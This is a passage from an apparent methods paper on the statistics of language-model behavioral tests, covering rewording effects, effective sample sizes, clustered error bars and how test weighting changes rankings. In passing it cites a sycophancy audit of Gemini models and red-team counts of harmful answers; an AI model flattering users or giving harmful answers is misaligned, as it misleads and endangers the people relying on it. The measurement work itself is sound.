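Most of the correlations persisted. Jev-1.14's correlation stayed between −0.72 and −0.76 in all five versions with coordinates, while GPT-6 Luna's varied more, from −0.21 to −0.58. With place names instead of coordinates, GPT-6 Luna's correlation weakened from −0.62 in the original wording to −0.01 with the reversed scale.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity which group a sentence mentions. They also measured how far apart the activity for the two groups was, relative to the spread within each. They did this with template sentences and with more natural paraphrases written by another language model. In GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age, the separation on paraphrases was between 24% and 57% of its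 value on templates, with a median of about 44%.

Despite this, the probes distinguished the groups almost perfectly. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random sentence about one group above a random sentence about the other, was never below 0.984. According to Hai and Li's formula, AUC is already above 0.997 at a separation of 4, and the separation on the templates was between 8 and 33 for these three models. Although these probes are not behavioral tests, a pass rate could hide a similar change. A model may pass 99% of cases in each of two wordings but be much closer to failure in one of them.

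### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Defenders of aggregate scores can reply that a buyer choosing between models needs to know only how they rank. If a rewording lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the buyer will still choose the same model.

*BiAxisBias* largely supports this reply. Its eight models form 28 pairs. Under each of four of the five wordings, at most one pair was in a different order from the ranking based on all five wordings together. Under the fifth ("Taking the statement as written ..."), four pairs changed order, though no model moved by more than two places. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes in every wording. The changes were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement, because each wording contributed a fifth of the data to the ranking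 it is compared with.

The older results fit the same pattern, in which systems tend to keep their order after rewording if the gap between them is wide, but often don't if it is narrow. BioRedditBERT beat XLM-RoBERTa on both kinds of sentence about the order of events. In HateCheck, Perspective was the most accurate of the four systems for all seven group names, and SiftNinja was the least accurate. The two BERT models ranked between those systems changed places depending on the group. The first scored 34.9% and the second 52.3% for women, but they scored 71.0% and 37.1% for disabled people.

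Rankings of a single model's weaknesses change more easily when the templates are reworded. In all three models for which Hai and Li tried paraphrases, age had the largest separation of the four kinds of bias on template sentences but only the third largest on paraphrases. A developer deciding which bias to work on first could therefore choose differently depending on which sentences were used.

The ranking of models can also change when the format of the task changes along with the wording. Gan and colleagues presented the same 200 statements in four formats modeled on existing bias tests, such as choosing the more natural of two sentences. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than LLaMA-3 70B in one format and 24 points more often in another, so a buyer looking for the less biased of the two would have chosen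 differently depending on the format.

A ranking is also of little use to a team that has only one model and must decide whether it is good enough to release. If a model may agree with at most 20% of the statements, a range of 14 points can easily include both acceptable and unacceptable scores.

Using more templates reduces both problems, and it need not require more responses. Gan and colleagues had a bank of answers to 360 templates, which varied in task, role, viewpoint and tone as well as in wording. They simulated two ways of sampling 200 responses per model. Putting all 200 statements through one template gave a score that differed from the whole-bank score by 10.63 points on average, and 20.6% of pairs were in the wrong order. Drawing 200 combinations of statement and template at random reduced these figures to 1.86 points and 4.8%.

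The comparison is a strong argument against generating a thousand cases from one template. Such cases also tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The comparison doesn't show that the average over the bank matches what users would experience, because nobody chose the 360 templates to represent real use.

### Whether a rewording changes the task

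These figures do not necessarily show that the results are unstable, because a reworded template may test something else. Seshadri and colleagues write that their rewordings "need not be semantically equivalent" to the originals, as long as they are similar in meaning. One of their rewordings of "{PERSON} feels {EMOTION}" is "{PERSON} is dealing with a/an {EMOTION} situation", which takes its words from a different list. "She feels angry" describes a person's state, while "She is dealing with an annoying situation" describes what has happened to her, so a model could reasonably score them differently.

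The drug tests have a similar problem. A third group of sentences about the order of events gives two lengths of time, as in "I was enduring Insomnia for 6 weeks, 8 weeks ago I started taking cymbalta". The models recognized between 25% and 48% of the harmful effects in these sentences. A model must compare the two numbers to get them right, so the failures may be errors in arithmetic.

This objection holds for some of the rewordings, but it can't explain all the results. The passive sentences in the inference test mean the same as the active ones, and neutral is the right answer to both. HateCheck's annotators had also confirmed the labels, whichever slur or group a case contained. The objection is generally weaker for bias tests too. A change in the task may explain why a model shows different amounts of bias on "She feels angry" and "She is dealing with an annoying situation", but an unbiased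 model should treat men and women alike in both.

If testers also raise this objection every time a rewording changes the results, they can never find that wording matters. BERT handled "The food is not poor" much better than sentences with the negation at the end, and a suite designer can reasonably treat these as two functionalities. But a designer who splits a functionality whenever two templates give different results will end up with one functionality for each sentence pattern. The pass rates would then accurately describe the model's performance on those patterns but would not show how well it handles negation in general.

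A control question can sometimes show that rewording has changed the task. Wongso and colleagues also asked their two models to rate places by infant mortality, for which the true figures are known. With the other wordings, both models' ratings correlated with those figures at 0.54 or higher. With the reversed scale, Jev-1.14's correlation fell to −0.17 with coordinates and −0.10 with place names, because it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible ratings. For Jev-1.14, the question had evidently become a test of following unusual instructions. GPT-6 Luna handled the reversed scale on this question, so confusion about the scale is a less likely explanation for its additional refusals when asked about intelligence.

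### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

To find out whether a model is unstable or the task has changed, researchers would have to check how people respond to the same rewordings. They could start with one functionality, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and ask several people to write ten templates for it without seeing any model's results. All ten would use the same word lists, so each sentence from one template would have a counterpart from every other template.

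Next, people who did not know the study's purpose would label the sentences, each seeing only one version of a sentence. This is a stricter check than asking experts whether two templates mean roughly the same thing, because it shows whether the rewording changes people's answers. The researchers would discard any template that people answered differently from the rest, and would use control questions to check that the models could follow the format.

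The researchers would then run several models on all ten templates, including the discarded ones, and repeat some identical prompts to measure random variation. For models like RoBERTa, which give the same output every time, they would instead train several copies with different random seeds to see whether the effect of wording appeared in only one copy. Suppose pass rates varied by 30 points across the ten templates. If removing the discarded templates reduced that range to the level of random variation, the original differences would be explained by those templates having changed the task. If the range stayed near 30 points, the models would be reacting to wording that does not affect people's answers, and a pass rate from any one template would be a poor measure of the functionality.

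Using several models would also show how far rankings hold when templates are reworded. From one kind of drug sentence to the other, the pass rate rose by 42 points for BioRedditBERT and 55 for XLM-RoBERTa, so most of the effect was common to both and their order did not change. With the reclaimed slurs, a word that was easy for one model was impossible for another, and the order changed completely. Researchers could calculate how much of the variation was common to all the models and how much was specific to each. A buyer could trust a ranking from a few templates only where most of the variation was common.

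The human labeling would be manageable. If five people labeled each sentence, ten templates with 50 sentences each would require 2,500 judgments, about an eighth of the number HateCheck's ten annotators made.

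## What a pass rate estimates and how certain the estimate is

Suppose a sentiment model passes 920 of 1,000 cases that a tester generated from one template, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". The 92% pass rate is exact for those cases, at least if the model always gives the same output for the same input. But people usually want to know something broader, such as how often the model would pass if the tester filled the template with other words, how often it handles a negated positive statement in any wording, or how often it gets negation right in the messages customers send.

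The usual error bar answers only the question about other words in the same template. Its formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. Here the standard error is 0.9 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from 90.3% to 93.7%. The formula assumes that the tester drew the cases independently and at random from the population she wants to describe. She can do this for fillings by having a program pick words at random from long lists. For wordings, she has a sample of one, and the rewordings of the drug templates described earlier moved pass rates by more than 40 points. She has not sampled customers' messages at all.

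Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, which allows conclusions about the skill the questions test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that the US standards agency NIST likewise separates accuracy on a benchmark from "generalized accuracy". A template suite needs an error bar that accounts for other possible templates, which is usually much wider than one that covers only the templates used.

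### Effective sample size

As noted earlier, cases from one template tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than independent cases. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They calculate how many independent cases would give equally precise results:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If ρ is 0, one result gives no information about the other, and if ρ is 1, the cases from a template either all pass or all fail.

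The formula follows from adding up the variances and covariances of the results. Each result has variance v = p(1 − p) and covariance ρv with each of the m − 1 other results from its template. The total over n cases therefore has variance nv + n(m − 1)ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the pass rate, (v/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is the same as for an independent sample of the effective size.

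HateCheck initially had 3,495 cases generated from 460 templates, an average of about 7.6 per template (m). These cases count as about 813 independent ones if ρ is 0.5 and about 557 if it is 0.8. Both values of ρ are illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes that each template produced the same number of cases.

Adding more cases from the same templates soon stops helping, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. For HateCheck at ρ = 0.5, this limit is 920. The inference test for gender bias described earlier had about two million sentence pairs from one template, so its effective size at ρ = 0.5 is about two.

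Individual functionalities have far fewer templates than the whole suite. HateCheck has 140 cases of hate expressed by negating a positive statement, or 20 templates if each is used once with each of the seven group names. At ρ = 0.5, the 140 cases count as only 35 independent ones. The first BERT model got 85.0% of the cases right. The ordinary 95% interval is 79% to 91%, but allowing for cases that share a template doubles its width, giving 73% to 97%.

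### Measured correlations

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of school mathematics questions from templates. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying only the number of templates they came from, and checked how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

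| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, so a reader could not tell from them that the last score was much less certain than the first. The estimated ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as precise an estimate as 13 independent problems. This ρ describes averages over 16 attempts at each problem. It would be lower for single attempts, which vary more by chance.

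Other benchmarks have lower values of ρ. Qiu also estimated ρ for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a value for responses to the same prompt, which reduces 8,830 responses to an effective sample size of 1,716. Miller gives ordinary and corrected standard errors for three benchmarks. The table's values of ρ for these benchmarks are inferred from the ratio of the two errors, assuming groups of equal size.

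| Benchmark | What the cases in a group share | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | A template | 0.74 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | A passage | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | A question | 0.28 |
| Gemini sycophancy audit | A prompt | 0.17 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | A passage | 0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | A repository | 0.04 |

GSM-Symbolic most resembles a CheckList suite because its cases share a sentence structure as well as a source. That makes 0.5 to 0.8 a plausible range for ρ in behavioral tests, but ρ also depends on the model, so testers should measure it on their own results.

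The calculation can go wrong. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules for maintaining industrial equipment. They report a ρ of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130. With a ρ that high, models would get nearly all or nearly none of a rule's questions right, but only 7.3% of rule-model pairs scored exactly 0% or 100%. Their intervals based on differences between rules are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample of about 500. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the reported ρ. In their rule-by-rule comparison of the top two models, equally good models would show a gap as large as the observed one about half the time by chance.

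### When every case passes

If a model passes every case, its observed pass rate p is 1, so p(1 − p) is zero and the ordinary error bar has no width, even though the model could still fail on other inputs. The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. A model that fails a share f of inputs passes all n independent cases with probability (1 − f)^n, which is 5% when f is about 3/n. So if a model passes 300 independent cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

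Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the rule puts its rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. This is useful if the harm in question is fairly common. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none in the test.

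Suppose the 300 cases come from ten templates and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 300/15.5, or about 19, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate.

This is an approximation, and Kaur warns against treating an effective sample size as a real count of trials. The exact bound depends on how failures are spread over templates, which ρ alone does not determine. If a model fails slightly more than half the cases from about a quarter of the templates and none from the rest, the bound is indeed about 15%. If the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, the same ρ gives a bound of about 7%. Both bounds are much weaker than the 1% that 300 independent cases would support.

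If every test passes, the tester also cannot estimate ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering. They have to use a value estimated from another model or an earlier version of the same one.

### How many changes an invariance test tries

The pass rate of an invariance test also depends on how many changes the tester makes to each input. In the earlier example, each change had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, so the pass rate fell from 98% with one change to about 82% with ten (0.98^10). It would fall to 36% with fifty.

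The changes are rarely independent, because a model that reacts to one place name in a tweet may well react to others. The pass rate would be 98% if all ten changes always flipped the answer together, and 80% if no two ever flipped it in the same case. A model that passes 82% of cases with ten changes each may therefore be more stable than one that passes 95% with a single change. Along with the pass rate, testers should publish the number of changes and the share of individual changes that did not change the answer.

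A share calculated over individual changes does not show whether the failures are concentrated in a few inputs. Average accuracy before and after a change can be even less informative. On a harder version of DiagnosticIQ with ten answer options, Claude Opus 4.6 got 58.7% of questions right, and 59.9% after De Silva and colleagues reworded the questions and reordered the options. It got only 48.0% right both times. About 11% of questions went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so almost none of the instability was visible in the averages.

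Repeated sampling raises the same difficulty in safety tests. Kaur discusses Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, which reports problems on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, because they see individual responses.

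### Better samples and better error bars

The simplest remedy is to spread the cases over more templates. In Qiu's experiment, using 100 templates instead of ten cut the standard deviation by more than two thirds. But writing templates takes human time and filling them takes almost none, so testers are tempted to write few templates and fill each one many times.

For an existing suite, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation finds how far each case's result is from the overall pass rate, multiplies these deviations for each pair of cases from the same template, and adds the products. If cases from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. When all templates have the same number of cases, this is nearly the same as computing a pass rate for each template and measuring how much those rates vary. On DROP,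 the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

The correction can change a study's conclusions. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tests a small language model after successive rounds of training, using 889 items from 25 templates. In one set of four training runs, the gains from the first two rounds remained clear after clustering the items by template. The third round added an average of 5.7 points, but the gain was clear in only one of the four runs.

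Clustered errors become unreliable when there are few templates. Qiu tried a related method that repeatedly resamples whole templates, and with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the pool score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench, the equivalent intervals for tasks from a single repository never contained the full score, because resampling one repository can't capture how repositories differ. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard error bars are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend Bayesian alternatives. Their warning probably applies to many large template suites too, because thousands of cases may have an effective sample size in the dozens.

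A tester with few templates can estimate ρ from problems based on other questions. Qiu used 15 other questions and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For the average success of single attempts, the widened intervals contained the pool score 93% to 98% of the time when several problems came from each template. Coverage fell to 76% with ten templates when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

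Another approach estimates how a model would score under many wordings without running all of them. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, present a method called PromptEval for prompt templates, the instructions that surround a benchmark question. It runs a small share of the combinations of template and question and predicts the rest. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

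1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is higher for templates that help the model and d is higher for harder questions. A template that did well on hard questions would be expected to do well on easy ones that nobody ran with it. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this gave accurate estimates for 100 templates at about the cost of running two in full.

The result is a distribution of scores instead of one number. A developer can look at the median for typical performance, or at the fifth percentile for users who word their requests badly. A behavioral suite could use the same method if several templates shared word lists and each set of words were treated as a question. But Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the templates.

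Messing's method divides the variation in scores among questions, prompt wordings, judging models and other sources. Adding questions reduces only part of this variation. For example, on data from Chatbot Arena, which compares pairs of chatbot answers, ordinary 95% intervals based on one prompt and one judging model were reasonably accurate for 100 comparisons. For 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average over all the prompts and judges only 78% of the time, because they were narrower but still centered on the result for one prompt and one judge.

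On MMLU, by contrast, wording mattered little. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt, which did not tell models to answer with a letter, because many of the responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but the estimated effect of wording depends heavily on which wordings the tester includes.

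### What the templates represent

All these methods treat the templates as a random sample from some population, but people choose which templates to write. Röttger and colleagues chose HateCheck's functionalities after reading earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. They wrote the cases by hand, deliberately varying the vocabulary and grammar. This is a sensible way to find faults, but nobody can state the probability that a given sentence would have entered the suite. At best, the corrected error bar describes how much the pass rate might vary if the same team wrote another set of templates in the same way.

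Random sampling is uncommon in benchmarks generally. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A suite's designers could get closer to random sampling by having several teams write templates independently and treating each team's templates as a group. They could also collect real messages that contain a negation and draw from those at random, though they would then have to label them.

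A precise pass rate may still measure the wrong skill. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks for it from the social sciences. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Researchers can do both checks at once by fitting a latent factor model, which uses a few hidden abilities to explain the correlations among many tests.

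HateCheck's two negation tests do badly on both checks. For the four models in the original study, the results were:

| Model | Hateful, by negating a positive statement | Harmless, by negating a hateful one | Hateful, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.4% | 3.8% | 100.0% |
| First BERT model | 85.0% | 12.8% | 82.9% |
| Second BERT model | 60.7% | 12.0% | 72.9% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 96.2% | 1.4% |

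The first negation test ranks the models in the same order as the profanity test and in nearly the opposite order to the other negation test. The most likely explanation is that all three tests mostly measure how readily a model labels a sentence hateful, though four models are too few for a proper factor analysis. Adding more templates would make each percentage more precise, but it wouldn't make the percentages better measures of how well a model handles negation.

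Applying test results to real use also requires separate evidence. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts does not limit the failure rate on another unless something links the two, since the failures may all lie in a region that the test rarely samples. The coverage bound described earlier depends on such a link.

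## How the weighting of tests decides which model ranks first

Even if every pass rate in a suite were exact and measured the right skill, two buyers could read the same results and choose different models because they averaged them differently. HateCheck's results for two BERT models are a real example. Röttger and colleagues trained the models on different collections of tweets and call them B-D and B-F, after Davidson and Founta, who led the teams that collected the tweets. The table shows both models' scores, calculated in four ways. Only the two models' case averages are published, and the other figures are derived from the results for each functionality and label. The last column is for an imaginary filter that labels every post hateful.

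| Average | B-D | B-F | Always "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case average | 63.2 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Functionality average (29) | 63.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Capability average (11) | 63.3 | 62.1 | 57.6 |
| Equal weight to hateful and harmless cases | 55.8 | 57.0 | 50.0 |

B-D wins under the first three averages and loses under the fourth, although neither model has changed a single answer. B-D gets 75.5% of the hateful cases and 36.0% of the harmless ones right, while B-F gets 65.5% and 48.5%. B-D is therefore 10 points better at catching hate and 12.5 points worse at leaving harmless posts alone. If w is the weight on hateful cases, the two models tie when

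10w = 12.5(1 − w)

which gives a w of about 56%. The last column of the table shows the weight that each average actually uses, because a filter that always answers "hateful" gets all the hateful cases right and nothing else. The first three averages put more than 56% of the weight on hateful cases, and the fourth puts 50%. (The 56% is only approximate for the second and third averages, which also change the weights within each label.)

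The two gaps are too large to be chance. Even if cases from the same template are strongly correlated (a ρ of 0.5), each gap is at least about three times its standard error. But B-F's overall lead of 1.2 points in the last row is only about one standard error, so the models are close to a tie with equal weights. Of the four real systems, Perspective ranks first and SiftNinja last under all four averages.

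### Weights that nobody chose

A useless filter that labels everything hateful beats both BERT models on the case average, because 2,563 of HateCheck's 3,728 cases are hateful. HateCheck has 18 functionalities for different ways of expressing hate and 11 for harmless contrasts. Most of the hateful ones have about 140 cases, while several of the harmless ones have between 30 and 100. This design is reasonable for finding faults, but it has the unintended effect that catching hate counts 2.2 times as much in the case average as leaving harmless posts alone. Misspelled hate, which has five functionalities, makes up 20% of the total, while harmless sentences that negate a hateful one make up less than 4%.

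Röttger and colleagues report accuracy separately for each label, which shows when a model gives every case the same label. SiftNinja, for example, scores 33.2% on the case average, slightly above the 31.2% for a filter that labels everything harmless. It scores below that filter on the other three averages, so by these measures a platform might have done as well with no filter at all.

Other suites are more lopsided. In CheckList's sentiment suite, minimum functionality tests, which are simple labeled sentences, make up 80% of a case average. Suppose one model passes 92% of those and 60% of the rest, and another passes 85% and 80%. The first model has the higher case average, 85.6% to 84.0%, but if the three types of test count equally, the second leads by 81.7% to 70.7%. In the paraphrase suite, Luz de Araujo and Roth count 46,000 minimum functionality, 13,000 directional and 3,000 invariance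 cases, so invariance makes up only about 5% of the case average. The reading suite has 10,000 minimum functionality cases, 2,000 invariance cases and no directional ones.

In the toxicity test described earlier, one template supplies 95% of the cases. This imbalance affects even Seshadri and colleagues' results on wording. Rewording more than doubled the measure of unequal false negatives in the pooled data, but the measure rises by only 41%, from about 2.2 to 3.1, if each of the five templates counts equally. EvalRS, the recommender competition, also had weights that its organizers did not intend.

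### What each weighting rule assumes

A buyer who rejects the accidental weights needs another rule for combining the test results. The table applies seven rules to HateCheck's four systems, and all its figures are derived.

| Rule | Main assumption | Best of four | Better BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to each functionality | The designers divided the task sensibly | Perspective | B-D |
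| Equal weight to each label | Accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts matters equally | Perspective | B-F |
| By use (0.7% of posts hateful) | Test accuracy carries over, and all errors are equally bad | SiftNinja | B-F |
| By use and severity (a miss is 200 times as bad) | Harms can be put on one scale | Perspective | B-D |
| Worst functionality | Only the weakest point matters | B-D | B-D |
| Mean win rate | Margins don't matter, and the right rivals are included | Perspective | B-D |
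| Dominance only | Passing more is better on every test | None | None |

People who weight tests equally because they have no reason to favor one still have to decide which units to treat as equal, and the first two rows rank the BERT models differently. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied this decision in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that at the time grouped 40 datasets into 16 scenarios and gave each scenario the same weight. Grouping is meant to keep a skill with many datasets from dominating. When they simulated other selections of datasets, two neighboring models at the top changed places 22% of the time with grouping and 14% without it. Datasets in the same scenario also ranked models no more similarly than datasets in different scenarios.

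They recommend leaving groups out of the overall score and, where possible, not combining distinct skills in one number. The evidence supports this advice for HELM, but applying it generally could backfire, because a suite with ten nearly identical spelling tests would produce a very stable ranking that mostly measured spelling.

### Weights by use and by severity

Weights can also follow expected use, as in the operational profiles described earlier. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common hate speech is from 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on September 21, 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labeled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. If HateCheck's hateful cases are given that weight, SiftNinja scores 86.1%, B-F 48.6%, Perspective 48.5% and B-D 36.3%. SiftNinja ranks first even though it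 misses 91% of the hateful cases, and a filter that labels everything harmless would score 99.3%.

Reweighting is limited partly because it still uses the old test cases. HateCheck's harmless cases were written to resemble hateful ones, so B-D's 36.0% on them is little evidence of how it would treat ordinary tweets. Tonneau and colleagues also measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful posts above the others. Across their models, it was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the real tweets. Some of this drop occurs because hateful posts are much rarer among the tweets, where a random ranking would score 0.7%, compared with about 69% on HateCheck. But the models also confused offensive posts with hateful ones. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful.

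Reweighting can't make up for missing tests. Political groups were among the most common targets in the tweets and accounted for 66% of the hate in German, but HateCheck has no cases about them. A tester who wants to weight by use therefore needs a sample of real posts as well as a list of frequencies.

Frequency also leaves out harm. If π is the share of posts that are hateful, and missing one is c times as bad as flagging a harmless post, B-D is a better choice than B-F when

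c·π / (1 − π) > 12.5 / 10 = 1.25

At a π of 0.7%, B-D comes first only if c is at least 178. This assumes that the HateCheck accuracies hold on real posts, which they almost certainly don't, but it gives the two buyers a specific figure to debate. In HateCheck itself, where 68.8% of cases are hateful, B-D comes first on the case average for any c above about 0.57.

A single c is still crude, because mistakes on harmless posts also vary in seriousness. Röttger and colleagues point out that a filter that removes reclaimed slurs penalizes the communities that hate speech targets, and that one that removes counter speech undermines people arguing against hate. A platform could give these errors extra weight, as ACES does for serious translation errors, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

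### Judging a model by its worst result

A platform whose users deliberately look for gaps in its filter may care most about the weakest point. The worst score needs no weights, but it does depend on how the tester groups the cases. These worst scores for HateCheck use plain means within each capability:

| Worst result among | B-D | B-F | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 functionalities | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
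| 11 capabilities | 21.2% | 31.4% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 labels | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 9.0% |

B-D comes first in the top row because it got 17 of 133 negated hateful statements right, one more than B-F. Perspective comes third, although it beats each BERT model on 23 of the 29 functionalities.

Some averages depend mostly on the lowest scores. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents try to make software run faster. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by that of an expert's solution. The benchmark raises any score below 0.001 to that value, then takes the harmonic mean. A task at this minimum adds 1,000 to the mean's denominator, while a task on which the agent matches the expert adds one. In the eight submissions they compared, the ten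 worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, and for Claude Opus 4.5 a single task carried a third.

They then limited any task to two units and left the agents' work unchanged. Six of the eight submissions changed rank. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third. The researchers don't claim that two units is the right limit, and recommend that users pick a rule that fits their purpose. Someone who can't tolerate even one disastrous patch may prefer the original rule. A single task has less effect on BELUGA's harmonic mean because that mean combines only two numbers, both of them averages.

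### Counting wins instead of points

Mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests. HELM originally used it because its scenarios have different metrics, and averaging the raw scores would mix different scales. The drawback is that a model's score depends on which rivals are included.

Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two models in HELM's own ranking, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether Cohere Medium, a weaker model, was in the table. They expect such reversals to be common, because companies often release several sizes of one model. The larger version beats the smaller one on nearly every test, while competing models beat the smaller one on fewer tests.

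Adding systems to a comparison based on HateCheck's results can also reverse the order of two systems already in it. With ties counting as half a win, B-D has a mean win rate of 52.9% among the four systems and B-F has 39.7%. If the comparison also included two near-copies of B-F, each getting one more case wrong than B-F in every functionality, B-F would beat them on all 29 functionalities, while B-D would beat them on only about 20. B-F's mean win rate would rise to 63.8% and B-D's to 61.4%, putting B-F ahead.

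Counting wins also ignores margins. B-D beats B-F on 20 functionalities, but one of those wins, on negated hate, is by the single test case mentioned above, while one of its nine losses, on neutral statements that name a group, is by 38 points.

Mean win rate is hard to game. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place, if training gave it a perfect score on each. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the typical model needed 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the plain mean. They also report that HELM Capabilities, a newer version of HELM, adopted the mean score in 2025 because mean win rate depends on which models are included and is sensitive to tiny differences in scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores.

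A tester could instead compare models two at a time and count which wins more tests. Each result doesn't depend on other models, but together the results may form a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked models on accuracy, speed and output length for a set of logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found similar cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam.

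The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can avoid all such problems if it uses only rankings and has to work for every possible set of them. Suppose a rule always puts three or more models in a consistent order, and ranks one model above another whenever every criterion does. Then it must either let one criterion decide everything or let the order of two models depend on how others rank. *Beyond Arrow* also describes patterns of rankings that prevent cycles, so a benchmark's designers can check whether their data fit one. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the scores themselves, but averaging assumes that a point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another.

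### Reporting a profile without a total

The most cautious option is to publish every pass rate and call one model better than another only if it dominates, meaning that it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Any weighted average that gives every test a positive weight will then rank the dominant model higher. But one model seldom dominates another. None of HateCheck's four systems dominates another across the 29 functionalities. When each system's results are reduced to two numbers, one for each label, Perspective dominates B-D. It would also dominate B-F if it had classified four more harmless cases correctly.

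Dominance can't rule out even a filter that labels everything hateful, because the filter gets 100% of the hateful cases right and no real system matches it there. A reader of the profile will reject it immediately, but only by deciding that its zero on the harmless cases outweighs its perfect score on the hateful ones, which is a judgment about weights.

### When the choice of weights matters little

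In several benchmarks from 2026, changing the weights barely changes the rankings. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models on building interactive data dashboards. Weighting every task equally left the order unchanged, and weighting every topic equally swapped only two models, whose scores were already too close to separate. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests 13 models on long financial tasks, gave two groups of metrics weights of 67% and 33%. Making these weights equal produced a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.974 with the original order, meaning that one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models change their manner of writing when prompted, found the same four models at the top under every combined score it tried, although the order of the first three depended on the weights.

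Weights have little effect on the ranking if one model is better at nearly everything, but a large effect if two models have opposite strengths, as B-D and B-F do. A tester can find out which situation applies by recalculating the ranking under a few defensible weighting rules, which takes almost no work once the tests have been run.

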